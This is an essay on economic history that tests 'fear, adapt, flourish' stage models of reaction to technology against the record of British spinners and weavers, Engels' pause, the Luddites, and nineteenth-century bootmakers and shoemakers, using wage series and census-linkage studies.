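# How well stage models of societal adjustment predicted past technology transitions

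## The stage story and how to test it

In a stage model of societal adjustment, a society responds to a new technology in a fixed sequence of stages. In the most common version, people are afraid, then adapt, then flourish. Writers have told this story about the printing press, the power loom, electricity and the computer, and they now tell it about artificial intelligence, usually as a reason to stay calm.

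The stage story answers an old worry. Economists use "displacement" for the loss of a job or task to a machine, and "technological unemployment" for what happens when machines replace workers faster than other work appears. *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) traces the argument back to the eighteenth century. In 1767 James Steuart thought machines would leave people idle only if they were introduced very suddenly, and then only for a time. David Ricardo, who had believed machinery good for everyone, wrote in 1821 that it was "often very injurious to the interests of the class of labourers", though he still expected demand for labour to rise in the long run. By 1901 Knut Wicksell had described a two-stage model, writing that the great inventions had at first reduced some workers to beggary and that wages would rise afterwards.

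Historians and economists have since studied at least seven transitions closely enough to test the stage story, from hand spinning in the 1770s to industrial robots after 1990. Testing it requires a version specific enough that evidence could contradict it.

### Segal's five stages

Edo Segal gives an explicit stage model in a chapter of a book about AI, [YOU] on AI's *The Pattern*. "Every technological transition follows five stages", Segal writes: threshold, exhilaration, resistance, adaptation and expansion. At the threshold the old method loses its purpose altogether, as when printing made copying a book by hand an act of devotion. The first users feel exhilaration. Resistance comes from the old practitioners, and Segal thinks it is reasonable because their loss is real. Adaptation means building what Segal calls dams, such as laws, standards and retraining. In the long run, expansion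 brings more capability than the old way could support, though "Not for everyone. Not equally."

Segal's most positive example is accounting. Accountants feared for their craft when VisiCalc, the first popular spreadsheet, appeared in 1979. Fifteen years later, according to Segal, more people worked in accounting than before, and they earned more. These overall gains don't show whether the clerks who had done the adding up still worked in the profession.

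The unhappy example is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Segal writes that they lost because nobody built dams for them, and adds, "But their children got the eight-hour day and the weekend." The eight-hour day became general in British industry around 1919, when a child born to a Luddite in 1812 would have been over a hundred.

Segal's warning that adaptation "is not guaranteed" is also hard to reconcile with a model in which every transition follows the same sequence. The Luddites missed the fourth stage, yet in the model their descendants still reach the fifth.

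### Perez's surges

The economic historian Carlota Perez works on a larger scale, studying whole economies over half-centuries. Her unit of analysis is the technological revolution, which Perez (2024) defines in *What Is AI’s Place in History?* as a "cluster of new and dynamic technologies, products and industries" that upends the economy and drives a long period of growth. One invention is not enough to make a revolution, so Perez puts plastics inside the age of mass production, and AI inside the age of information and communications technology (ICT) that began in the 1970s.

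Perez (2012), in *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, divides each surge of growth in two. In the installation period, which lasts two or three decades, finance leads. Investors pour money into the new industries while the state stands aside, some people and regions grow very rich, others lose their livelihoods, and the boom ends in a crash. The turning point is the recession that follows, when the anger of those left behind presses on governments. In the deployment period, another two or three decades, regulation and public policy spread the technology and its gains across the economy, and the result is a golden age. Perez's dates are these:

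| Surge | Start | Boom during installation | Turning point | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | 1771 | Canal mania | 1793–97 | Great British leap |
| Steam and railways | 1829 | Railway mania | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| Steel and heavy engineering | 1875 | Global infrastructure funded from London | 1890–95 | Belle Époque, Progressive Era |
| Oil, cars and mass production | 1908 | Roaring Twenties | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | Post-war golden age |
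| ICT | 1971 | Dotcom and internet mania | 2007–? | Not yet begun |

Perez supports the pattern with the share of income going to the richest tenth of American taxpayers. That share was nearly half before the crashes of 1929 and 2007, and about a third in the 1950s and 1960s. The figures are striking, but they cover two surges in one country.

Perez is more cautious about how transitions end than most people who borrow the model. Perez argues that the length of a turning point depends on governments, and that the same mass-production technology supported Keynesian democracies, fascism and Soviet socialism. Perez gives jobs less attention. In *Are We on the Verge of a New Golden Age?*, a roundtable in the magazine strategy+business, Perez grants that every revolution destroys old jobs but says that jobs in construction, retail, services and government made up for them after 1945. The model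 does not cover whether the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones.

### The short version

Most readers encounter the story in a much shorter form. In November 2026 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, published Rikki Schlott's commentary *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026), whose headline continues "But History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". A column in The Washington Times (2026) gives a long list of technologies that once worried people, from farming and iron to vaccines and computers, and concludes that "history gives us ample guidance".

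Jason Feifer, editor in chief of the magazine *Entrepreneur*, offers a short version of the stage model. In an interview with HumanProgress, a Cato project, he names four phases, "panic, adaptation, new normal and wouldn't go back". He arrived at them by watching businesses get through the Covid-19 pandemic, and then applied them to history. His favourite case is the bandleader John Philip Sousa, who argued in 1906 that the phonograph would stop mothers singing to their children. Feifer replies that he both sings to his children and plays them Spotify. This answers Sousa's worry about lullabies, but not the worry he and his fellow musicians also had about their livelihoods.

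Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* gives a mainly political version of the stage story. A political backlash is organized resistance to a technology or its effects, by riot, strike, vote or law. The article argues that very few groups of workers have ever blocked a technology for good, because the winners outnumber the losers. It also uses the textbook terms "displacement effect", for the loss of jobs, and "compensation effect", for the new jobs and higher wages that come later. It concedes that for AI the gap between the two could be longer than before and "maybe unbridgeable".

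### The scholarly case for optimism

Mokyr and colleagues make the best-documented case that the fear of technological unemployment has usually been wrong. They find no sign that the Industrial Revolution caused it on a large scale. The machines of the time could do only a limited number of the things people do, and they raised demand for mechanics, supervisors, and accountants to run firms of unprecedented size. Most importantly, inventors made new products, and whole industries grew up around them. This created new work, meaning occupations and tasks for people that did not exist before the technology spread. A handloom weaver's child, for example, could become a telegraph operator. For the same reason, Mokyr and colleagues distrust forecasts based on lists of present-day occupations, which can show the jobs that may disappear but leave out any that may be created.

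They make large concessions that popular retellings tend to leave out. After 1815 the factories "quite rapidly wiped out" the handloom weavers and frame knitters. The real incomes of most home-based workers fell while factory wages rose. By many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity. They write that the transition was "by and large a one-generation affair", which is more reassuring for the country than for the people who lived through it. The American labour economist Ewan Clague made the same point bluntly in 1935, predicting that the surplus of older workers would be "eliminated by age and death".

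Mokyr and colleagues do not treat the past as a guarantee. They call it "frighteningly plausible" that machines able to reason and perceive will make this time different. They respond with the law of comparative advantage, which holds that people gain from specializing in what they do relatively best, even if a machine does everything better. The law implies that most workers will have something useful to do, but it does not determine their wages, and Mokyr and colleagues accept that some wages may need public subsidies.

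The economic historians Schneider and Vipond (2023), in *The Past and Future of Work*, argue that debates about automation rest on simplistic histories of the Industrial Revolution, which give an "overly optimistic view" of earlier shocks. They accept that new jobs have outnumbered lost ones over two centuries. Their disagreement with the optimists is about the harms this total leaves out, namely spells of unemployment, skills that lost their value, and disadvantages that may have passed to the next generation or persisted in particular places. So the scholarly dispute is partly about how many jobs there were afterwards, but much of it is about who held them.

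### Five claims

Taken together, these versions contain five claims that the historical record could contradict.

1. **Fear comes early and fades.** Protest and public worry should peak while the technology is new and decline as it spreads. A backlash that arrives decades late, or keeps returning, counts against the claim.
2. **Displaced workers find comparable work.** This is about incumbents, the people already working in a trade when the machine arrives. The fair comparison is with similar workers whose trades survived, since in a growing economy a weaver could earn more than before and still have fallen far behind.
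3. **Later cohorts are no worse off.** This is about entrants, the people, mostly young, who would have joined the trade had the machine not come. The claim holds if they end up in jobs about as good.
4. **Living standards rise broadly within a stated time.** None of the popular versions states one. Forty years, roughly a working life, is a generous allowance. The rise has to appear in ordinary people's wages as well as in output, because the two can part for a long time. Historians call the decades of early British industrialization in which output per worker rose and real wages barely did Engels' pause.
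5. **Politics settles into reform.** Governments should end by protecting people, through insurance, factory law or schooling. The defeat of the protesters is not enough. Britain answered the Luddites with some 12,000 soldiers and a law that made machine breaking a capital crime, and it would be odd to score that as adaptation.

The fourth claim already fits somewhat poorly with Perez's scheme, in which the first decades of the nineteenth century are a golden age. Mokyr and colleagues cite estimates by the economic historian Charles Feinstein that British wages barely rose before 1815 and rose less than 30 percent between the 1780s and the mid-1850s.

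### A town with a thousand jobs

The second and third claims are easy to confuse because the usual statistics combine incumbents and entrants. A hypothetical town shows how much the two claims can differ.

The town has 1,000 jobs and 1,000 people who want them, and everyone earns 20 shillings a week. A hundred of the workers are ropemakers, all aged 45. A ropemaking machine arrives, and within a month all hundred are out of work. Sixty find labouring jobs at 12 shillings a week, and the other forty never work again. As a group, the ropemakers now earn 720 shillings a week, down from 2,000.

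Employment drops to 960 and stays there for twenty years, while in the other trades young workers replace old ones one for one. When the ropemakers turn 65, a hundred young people start work in their place, at an engine works that pays 22 shillings. Employment is then back at 1,000 and average pay has risen from 20 shillings to 20.2, but none of the ropemakers ever earned 20 shillings again.

Total employment can recover much sooner than that. If the engine works had opened in the second year and hired forty young people from the countryside, employment would have dipped for two years and then fully recovered, even though the same forty ropemakers were still idle and the same sixty were still on 12 shillings.

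The ropemakers suffered scarring, which is lower earnings or employment that lasts for years after a person loses a job. The machine displaced them in a month, but the harm lasted two decades. Scarring is one case of hysteresis, which is damage that persists after its cause has ended. Hysteresis can also affect a place, as when the ropemakers' street loses its shops and then its young families, and stays poor after work returns to the district. It can affect an economy if long unemployment leaves many people whom employers no longer want to hire.

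The town adjusted by cohort replacement, as older workers retired and younger ones trained for something else. The ropemakers were a lost generation, an age group that bears the losses from a transition and never shares in its gains.

In this version the second claim fails and the third holds. The third fails too if the engine works pays 22 shillings only to experienced hands. A boy who would have been a ropemaker then starts at 10 shillings and earns less than young workers in other trades into his thirties. The machine has now done lasting harm to entrants as well, although total employment still returns to 1,000.

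Testing the second claim therefore requires records that follow the same people over many years, such as linked census returns or pension files. These records are scarce for most of history, and much confident writing about adaptation relies on aggregate figures.

### Two ways to escape a test

Stage models rarely specify how long each stage lasts, and neither Segal nor Feifer does. If wages have not risen forty years after a machine is introduced, a defender of the model can say that adaptation is still going on, and nothing in the model would show otherwise. Segal places the present in the fourth stage but also describes the third, resistance, as under way, and gives no rule for telling them apart.

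Perez is much more specific, but her stage boundaries are still flexible. She gives the length of an installation period as two or three decades, but by the dates on her 2012 chart, the five periods lasted 22, 19, 15, 21 and 36 years. The turning points lasted between two and fourteen years, and the fifth has no end date. Perez's list of *Articles and Blogs* includes a 2022 piece on why the ICT installation period had lasted so long, although the 2012 chart had ended it in 2007. The scheme can still be useful for describing the past, but forecasting with it requires writing down three things beforehand: the event that starts the clock, the evidence that would show a stage had ended, and a deadline.

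The choice of cases can also shield the stage story from refutation. Every item on the Washington Times list is something people adopted and kept, and Feifer's last phase, "wouldn't go back", can only describe such things. Suppose people feared ten new machines, kept six, and dropped four because the fears proved right. A writer who looks around for examples will find the six and conclude that fear is always mistaken. Such lists seldom include technologies that stalled, such as supersonic airliners.

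The same filter applies to people. Feifer likes to tell audiences that they come from the future, meaning that they live happily with what their great-grandparents dreaded. That is true, but they are also the entrants' descendants, born after other people had borne the losses. He drew his four phases from interviews with successful entrepreneurs, which leaves out those who failed.

Careful histories of displacement only partly avoid this problem because they cover only technologies that were adopted. They can show how workers fared after adoption, but not how often fear prevented the adoption of harmful technologies.

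## Hand spinners and weavers in Britain, 1770 to 1850

Around 1770 hand spinning was probably the largest occupation in Britain after farming. Women and children twisted wool, flax or cotton fibres into yarn on a wheel at home, usually for a merchant who supplied the fibre and paid by the piece. By the 1830s factories had taken over the work. Benjamin Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* (2026), calls this the largest case of technological unemployment yet examined. Popular versions of stage models rarely mention it.

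### The spinners

Schneider, summarizing a longer article in *Past & Present*, estimates that about 700,000 people, or 8 percent of the British population, spun around 1770. So many people were needed because one handloom weaver could use the yarn of as many as ten spinners, as the economic historian Joyce Burnette notes. Few of the women who spun did nothing else. They worked in the fields at harvest and spun when the farms had no work for them, so in some months spinning could be the only paid work available.

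Inventors mechanized cotton first, because it was the easiest fibre, and then wool and flax. Between 1760 and 1830, output per spinner rose more than a hundredfold. A visitor to a wool-spinning factory in 1794, whose account Fordham University reproduces online, estimated that one girl at a machine did the work of at least a hundred hand wheels. The owner said that many parents objected to sending their daughters, but that others were poor and had no work for them.

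Humphries and Schneider (2018), in *Stranded spinsters*, put factory wages in the 1790s at about twice what hand spinning had paid over the century. But there were few factory jobs, and the early mills stood beside the rivers of the Peak District and south-west Lancashire, while spinners had lived all over the country. Many mill owners struggled to recruit families and took orphans from the workhouses instead. In the 1851 census, factory spinning employed less than 1 percent of the population, and more than half of those workers were men and boys. Although the population had more than doubled since 1770, there were at most about 210,000 jobs where there had once been 700,000.

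Some of the other women surely found work elsewhere, but it is hard to say how many. Britain had no unemployment statistics, so Schneider used more than 200 written sources. The agricultural writer Arthur Young toured England around 1770 and found work for women widely available, with spinning in more than half of the places he described. In his 1797 survey of the poor, Frederick Eden found only a handful of places where work was scarce or seasonal. In 1834 a royal commission on the Poor Law, the system of parish relief, published the replies of 1,563 parishes to its questions. Of these parishes, 34 percent reported little or only irregular work for women, and 14 percent reported none. Seasonal work was reported by 19 percent, some of which were also in the first group.

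Schneider also compared the places that appear in both Young's books and the 1834 replies. Around 1770, women could find work in all of them, and that work was scarce or irregular in only one. More than 40 percent of the places had spinning work around 1770, and none did in 1834. By then, half had little or irregular work for women, and more than a fifth had only seasonal work. This comparison is the best evidence in the study because it rules out the possibility that Young visited busier places.

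Sources like these can show where women had work, what kind it was, and what local people thought had ended it. They cannot yield an unemployment rate, because the replies count parishes rather than women, so a hamlet counts as much as a town. Parish officers and clergymen wrote most of the replies, and they cared about the cost of relief. Other causes were also at work, since Humphries and Schneider note that arable farms were hiring fewer people in the same decades. However, a number of parishes mentioned spinning even though the commission had not asked about it. Some scholars have argued that women left paid work because they preferred housework or leisure, but the parishes reported too little work for the women who wanted it.

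These records do not trace individual spinners, so they provide no direct test of the claim that displaced workers find comparable work. They do provide a test of the claim about later cohorts, and the evidence goes against it. A woman who was 30 in 1780, when the cotton machines were spreading, would have been 84 in 1834. In wool and flax, where the machines came later, some of the women short of work in 1834 had once spun for a living themselves. Many of the others must have been the daughters and granddaughters of spinners. In half of the matched places, fifty years of cohort replacement had not been enough to end the shortage of work.

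The loss of hand spinning left households dependent on a man's wage before men's wages were high enough to support a household, according to Humphries and Schneider. Many fell back on parish relief. Schneider thinks the disappearance of spinning is probably one important reason women's paid employment in Britain did not return to its pre-industrial level until the 1980s.

### The weavers

For the handloom weavers, most of them men, the first effect of the spinning machines was a boom. Cheap yarn poured out of the mills and somebody had to turn it into cloth. The economic historian Robert Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, follows the cotton weavers from this boom to their ruin:

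| Year | Share of cotton cloth woven by power | Handloom weavers | Power looms (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | none | 37,000 | none |
| 1792 | none | 95,000 | none |
| 1806 | 0% | 184,000 | hundreds |
| 1812 | 1% | 208,000 | 2,400 |
| 1820 | 10% | 240,000 | 14,000 |
| 1832 | 55% | 227,000 | 100,000 |
| 1835 | 71% | 188,000 | 109,000 |
| 1845 | 95% | 60,000 | 225,000 |
| 1850 | 97% | 43,000 | 250,000 |
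| 1860 | 100% | 10,000 | 400,000 |

These figures are estimates. For the earlier years, Allen divided the yarn that hand weavers must have used by a standard amount per weaver. This method is reasonable but leaves out how many people wove part-time.

Weavers' pay rose and fell with the trade. A weaver's nominal pay was 75 pence a week in 1770, 276 pence in the peak year of 1805, and 75 pence again by 1830, according to an Edwardian statistician's figures cited in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Nicholas Crafts, 2020). Allen calculates that from 1793 to 1817 weavers earned on average 93 percent more than they would have if their pay had kept its old relation to a building labourer's. By the middle of the century, the building labourer earned three to four times as much as the weaver.

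Allen argues that the good years helped to bring on the bad ones. Edmund Cartwright had patented a power loom in the 1780s and spent about £30,000 on it without ever making a profit. William Horrocks of Stockport patented a better one in 1802. Its shuttle crossed the cloth about 35 times a minute, averaged over the day, while a good hand weaver managed 65. The power loom could still compete because factories ran their looms for 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women at lower wages, and because from 1803 a new machine for stiffening the threads let one weaver and an assistant mind two looms.

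Even so, the slow loom was profitable only because hand-woven cloth was expensive. In the boom a standard piece cost about 300 pence, and Allen's cost model implies that at this price a power loom broke even at 33 crossings a minute, just under the 35 that Horrocks had achieved. If weavers had earned only their old 70 percent of a building labourer's wage, the piece would have cost 245 pence and the loom would have needed about 70 crossings a minute to break even. Looms did not reach that speed until around 1820, and somebody would have had to pay for the extra development with no income from the machine. The closeness of the break-even speed to Horrocks's is suggestive, but it depends on the costs of a model mill that Allen projected back from later years. The Ulster linen trade offers some independent support. Weavers there earned so little that manufacturers kept using handlooms in the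 1840s, and they switched to power looms only after the Famine had cut the labour supply and wages rose in the 1850s.

Allen similarly argues that spinners' high wages made the first spinning machines worth inventing. Humphries and Schneider dispute this in *Spinning the Industrial Revolution*, reporting that spinners' wages did not rise in the eighteenth century.

The power loom explains only part of the collapse in hand weavers' pay. In Bolton, a weaving town north-west of Manchester, average weekly pay was 26s 8d in 1797–1804, 20s in 1804–11, 14s 7d in 1811–18, 8s 9d in 1818–25 and 6s 4d in 1825–32. A week's pay bought 100 pounds of wheat flour in the first period and 38 in the last. By 1811–18 pay had already fallen by almost half, while power looms were still weaving a small fraction of the country's cotton. Crowding is a more likely cause of this early decline, since high pay had drawn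 in tens of thousands of new weavers and their numbers kept rising until about 1820. Power looms then ended any chance that pay would recover.

The weavers thus went through something like the stages, but out of order, prospering first. Many of those hurt by the decline had been drawn into weaving by the boom. A boy who learned to weave at 14 in 1805, the best year for weavers, would have been 39 in 1830, when weavers' money wages were back at their 1770 level.

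The number of handloom weavers fell by two-thirds between 1835 and 1845. Death and retirement could hardly explain such a large drop in ten years, so many weavers must have left the trade, but the counts do not show whether they found other work. The claim that displaced workers find comparable work fails at least for those who stayed.

### Engels' pause

Spinners and weavers were a minority of the workforce by the 1840s, and a defender of the stage story could accept their losses and point to everyone else. But wages in general were slow to rise as well. Friedrich Engels described the misery of English workers in a book of 1845, and Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, named the period after him. On the estimates Allen used, output per worker rose 46 percent between 1780 and 1840 and the real wage, meaning what wages could buy, rose 12 percent. Over the next sixty years output per worker rose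 90 percent and the real wage 123 percent. The annual rates of growth show where the break came:

| Period | Output per worker | Real wage |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen explains the pause with a small model of the economy. Output is Y = f(AL, K, T), where K is capital, T is land and AL is effective labour, the number of workers (L) multiplied by an index of technology (A). Inventions raise A. Allen also assumes that people save out of profits and rents but not wages.

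1. After 1800 inventions spread faster and A rises more quickly. This has the same effect as a sudden increase in the number of workers, because there is now less capital for each unit of effective labour.
2. Capital is scarce, so its return goes up. Allen finds that the profit rate rose from about 10 percent in the late eighteenth century to over 20 percent in the middle of the nineteenth.
3. Firms could not easily substitute labour for capital. (In the language of the model, the elasticity of substitution is below one.) When capital becomes scarce in such an economy, its price rises by more than its relative quantity falls, and so its owners get a larger share of income. In Allen's figures their share went from about 20 percent to over 40, while labour's fell from about 60 percent to around half.
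4. Owners save part of their larger income and invest it, in mills and machines but also in houses and railways.
5. By about the middle of the century there is enough capital to match the new technology. From then on wages rise with output.

Allen then ran the model with parts of the history removed. With technology improving only at its pre-industrial rate, there was no growth and no rise in inequality. With the inventions but no population growth, wages kept up with output and the pause disappeared, because the country did not have to equip extra workers. *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) uses a different method and also attributes the stagnant wages to rapid population growth.

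Allen therefore treats a lag of some decades between productivity and wages as part of how the growth happened. He writes that wage growth in step with productivity "was not a viable option", since profits had to pay for the investment. That follows if only property owners save. If governments or foreign lenders had supplied more of the capital, wages would have caught up sooner in the same model.

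### Rival wage series

Historians have argued about living standards in these years at least since T. S. Ashton reopened the question in 1949, and the size of the pause depends on whose figures one uses. Crafts collects the main estimates of how much real earnings rose between 1780 and 1840:

| Estimate | Rise in real earnings, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Feinstein's money wages with Allen's price index | 18% |
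| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

Output per worker rose about 39 percent over the same years, according to Crafts, who corrected Allen's estimate of 46 percent. Real wages rose less than a third as much on Charles Feinstein's figures, but more than output per worker on Gregory Clark's.

Much of the gap between Feinstein and Clark comes from prices. In *Pessimism Preserved* (2007), Allen combined what seemed the best components of each man's price index, and the result was much closer to Feinstein's. Most series start from a day's pay and assume how many days people worked. In *Unreal wages*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf instead use the pay of men on annual contracts, and conclude that the usual assumption is too low for the industrial period. If they are right, incomes rose more than the older series suggest, but partly because people worked more days.

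Crafts adjusts Allen's wage data for the prices of what Britain produced, which matter to employers, instead of the prices of what workers bought. The two sets of prices diverged because British factories were making cloth ever more cheaply, much of it for export, while workers spent most of their money on food and rent. By Crafts's measure, wages nearly kept up with output per worker. Crafts therefore finds that labour's share of national income rose from 55.8 percent in 1800 to 60.2 percent in 1860, whereas Allen has it falling to 44.4 percent. Profits did take a larger share, but at the expense of landlords. In this account, wages grew slowly mainly because productivity did, and steam power added almost nothing to growth before 1830.

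Crafts thinks anyone who wants to warn about machines and inequality should look for an example other than the Industrial Revolution. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, goes further in *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI*, calling the pessimistic account "at best contested and, at worst, simply wrong".

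The choice of starting date matters less for the claim that living standards rise within forty years. In the series Crafts prefers, a worker's earnings could buy 10 percent more in 1810 than in 1770. Measured from 1800, when the new industries were becoming large enough to affect the whole economy, the rise was 16 percent by 1840. By 1850 the rise since 1770 was 49 percent. Only the most optimistic figures comfortably support the claim. Feinstein (1998), in *Pessimism Perpetuated*, also allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns, and found that the average working-class family was less than 15 percent better off in the 1850s than in the 1780s.

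Suppose a labourer earned 8 shillings a week in 1780 and his wife earned 2 by spinning, and that by 1840 her spinning income had gone and nothing had replaced it. If his real wage rose by 18 percent, as in Allen's series, the household's income fell from 10 shillings to about 9s 5d at constant prices. If it rose by 46.5 percent, as in Clark's, the household's income rose to about 11s 9d. Whether the family gained or lost depends on the series, but in both cases it did much worse than the man's wage alone would suggest.

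New work also appeared. Crafts notes that the number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6 to 15.4 percent of all families. The growth of new work is the part of the stage models that holds up best, though these figures don't show how many of the families had a weaver or a spinner for a parent.

### Machine breakers and petitioners

Workers attacked spinning machines in the 1770s. In 1780 a pamphleteer proposed taxing the machines, in what Schneider thinks may be the first proposal for an automation tax. Parliament looked into the distress in Lancashire that year but did nothing.

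The cotton weavers petitioned for a legal minimum wage. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history of the period, cites evidence given to Parliament in 1808 that most of the leading manufacturers in Bolton wanted one too. Employers who paid decently had reason to fear being undercut. Parliament had already passed an arbitration law for the trade and amended it in 1804, but neither version worked. Parliament refused to set a minimum wage. John Fielden, himself a cotton manufacturer, proposed one again in 1835, when much less of the hand-weaving trade remained.

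The Luddite attacks began in Nottinghamshire in March 1811. Ned Ludd, whose name the protesters signed to their letters, did not exist (Conniff, 2011, *What the Luddites Really Fought Against*). Nottinghamshire's stocking knitters had worked on frames for two centuries and objected mostly to employers who used them to make shoddy goods with cheap, untrained labour. In Yorkshire, cloth finishers broke machines that replaced them. In Lancashire, crowds attacked power looms in 1812, when the looms wove about 1 percent of the country's cotton cloth.

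The government sent troops, brought in the death penalty and set up a special court at York, where the authorities hanged 17 men in January 1813. Attacks resumed in the Midlands in 1816 and then died out.

The record up to this point fits the claim that fear comes early and fades, but later events do not. In 1826, more than two decades after Horrocks's patent, Lancashire weavers were close to starvation, and crowds destroyed about a thousand power looms in a few days. Farm labourers were breaking threshing machines in 1830. The fact that different trades faced different machines does not fully explain these later attacks, because Lancashire weavers rioted against the power loom in both 1812 and 1826, and the 1826 riots were worse.

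### What the Luddites' children got

Segal credited the Luddites' children with the eight-hour day and the weekend. The eight-hour day came far too late for a child born in 1812, and the other reforms can be set against the same child's age:

| Year | Change | Child's age |
|---|---|---|
| 1833 | First factory law with inspectors; limits on children's hours in textile mills | 21 |
| 1834 | New Poor Law | 22 |
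| 1847 | Ten-hour day for women and young people in textile mills | 35 |
| 1850 | Textile mills must release them by 2 p.m. on Saturdays | 38 |
| 1908 | Eight-hour law for coal miners; first old-age pensions | 96 |
| 1919 | Eight-hour day general in industry | 107 |
| 1930s to 1950s | Two-day weekend spreads | over 115 |

The children who worked in textile mills got the ten-hour day and Saturday afternoons off, but only well into adulthood. Their grandchildren were old when the eight-hour day came, and their great-grandchildren got it too. *The Engels Pause*, an entry in You On AI's online guide, is more accurate in saying that the gains spread in the end, "but not to those who bore the costs of waiting".

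Even the reforms that came sooner were of little use to the people the machines had displaced. The factory acts protected workers who had factory jobs. The New Poor Law made relief harsher by trying to confine it to the workhouse for anyone fit to work, and it was based on the same inquiry in which hundreds of parishes had reported too little work for women. Humphries and Schneider find that the reformers put most of their effort into discouraging early marriage, large families and illegitimacy, and made only a half-hearted effort to help people move to the factory districts. In 1841 a royal commission on the handloom weavers advised against regulating their wages, and by 1845 there were a quarter as many weavers as in 1820.

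## Bootmakers and shoemakers in the nineteenth century

Historians can trace bootmakers from one job to the next, which surviving records do not allow for large numbers of hand spinners or weavers. By the time machines reached bootmaking, the British and American censuses listed nearly everyone by name, age and occupation every ten years, so a historian can look for a bootmaker from the 1861 census in the 1871 census. Using these records, Hillary Vipond found that men already in the trade in England mostly kept their work while young men stopped joining it. But William Cockriel found that shoemakers in the United States lost the equivalent of years of wages and that their children lost about as much.

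### English bootmaking, 1851 to 1911

About 220,000 people in England made boots in 1851, roughly one worker in thirty, according to the economics newsletter Platypus Economics. They worked by hand and lived in every county. Cordwainers, mostly men, made the shoes, and binders, usually women, sewed together the leather pieces of the upper. In the United States, the Singer sewing machine mechanized binding in 1852. Vipond (2020), in *Technological Unemployment in Victorian Britain*, writes that organized workers kept the machine out of England in 1855, but employers were using it by 1858. Nearly every county later lost 90 percent of its binders. In at least one district, thousands of bootmakers struck for more than a year against the new methods.

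The usual census statistics don't show most of this change. Householders described each person's work in their own words, and statisticians sorted the descriptions into about 800 categories, mostly by industry. A binder sewing at home and a machinist in a Northampton factory could both count as bootmakers. The original descriptions distinguish about 15,000 occupations (Vipond 2022, *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*).

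Vipond started from over 170 million individual census records, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*. She used machine learning to sort the job descriptions by task, such as riveting or machine sewing. She could then count how many people did each task in each county at each census.

Total employment in the industry hardly changed, from about 220,000 in 1851 to about 213,000 in 1911. But Vipond (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain*, found that 152,000 artisanal jobs had disappeared and 144,000 new ones had emerged. The new jobs were for sewing machinists, riveters and machine operators, and for the foremen, clerks and accountants whom larger firms needed. So many emerged because machines made boots cheaper and people bought more. The number of people in England doubled over the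 same sixty years, though, so the industry employed a much smaller share of the population.

Artisanal jobs declined in every county, while nearly half of the new jobs were in Northamptonshire and Leicestershire. A boy in Devon who wanted to work in a boot factory would probably have had to move to the Midlands.

Vipond then traced individuals through successive censuses by matching details such as name, age and place of birth. The linked records show that machines rarely displaced existing bootmakers, particularly the men. Instead, young men increasingly chose not to enter the artisanal trade.

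Women seem to have done worse. Vipond's preliminary 2020 estimate of technological unemployment among female bootmakers was about 30,000. A binder could have retrained as a sewing machinist, also mostly a woman's job, but she would often have had to leave home for the work. Women are also harder to follow from one census to the next because most changed their surnames when they married.

For men, the English evidence mostly supports the claim that incumbents find comparable work, since most of them did not need to change jobs. Whether the claim about later cohorts holds depends on what young men did instead of entering the trade. A boy who turned down an apprenticeship for a better-paid job on the railways lost nothing, but one who became a labourer because no bootmaker would take him on may have lost a good deal. The fall in entry does not distinguish between these cases.

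### How a trade can shrink without layoffs

Vipond's explanation is that the machines spread slowly. Some demand for the old skills lasted for decades, and the men who had those skills could meet it. That left little room for newcomers, who had to look elsewhere.

In a hypothetical county with 1,000 hand bootmakers spread evenly between the ages of 15 and 65, about 20 reach 65 each year. If demand for hand work falls by 20 jobs a year, every bootmaker can stay until retirement as long as nobody joins the trade. If it falls by 60 jobs a year, 40 people a year have to find other work, even with no newcomers.

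The English trade was close to the gentler case. About two-thirds of the jobs in the artisanal occupations disappeared over sixty years, or just under 2 percent a year. Old age and death could account for most of a decline at that pace. Some declines within the period were faster, such as the collapse of binding after 1858.

### American shoemakers after the McKay stitcher

Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026) write in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, a Brookings Institution article on industrial robots, that nineteenth-century artisan shoemakers suffered "permanent lifetime earnings losses" and that the shock also lowered their children's career prospects. This matches the findings of Cockriel's (2024) University of Chicago dissertation, *Technological Disruption in the 19th Century United States*.

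The United States had more than 130,000 shoemakers in 1860, about 2 percent of its workers. Sewing machines had already sped up work on the uppers, but sewing on the sole was still slow handwork. Lyman Blake invented a machine that stitched the upper, the inner sole and the outer sole together in a single seam. He sold the patent to the businessman Gordon McKay, and manufacturers began using the machine in 1861. A worker with a McKay stitcher could sew soles 60 times faster than an artisan. By 1871 the machines were producing about 40 percent of American shoes.

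McKay leased the stitchers and charged a royalty on the shoes they made. In 1870 there were only about 700 of them, in 15 counties, and over half were in Massachusetts. Shoemakers elsewhere met the machine as competition from factory shoes that arrived by rail, and the competition was stiffer where shipping was cheap. Cockriel measured it as follows:

Exposure of county c = the sum, over all other counties d, of τ^(−θ) × M

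Here M is the number of stitchers in county d, τ is the cost of shipping goods from d to c, and θ sets how sharply trade falls as that cost rises. Cockriel scaled the result so that one unit is one standard deviation. Most of Iowa scores about zero, and Boston's county has the highest score, 2.5.

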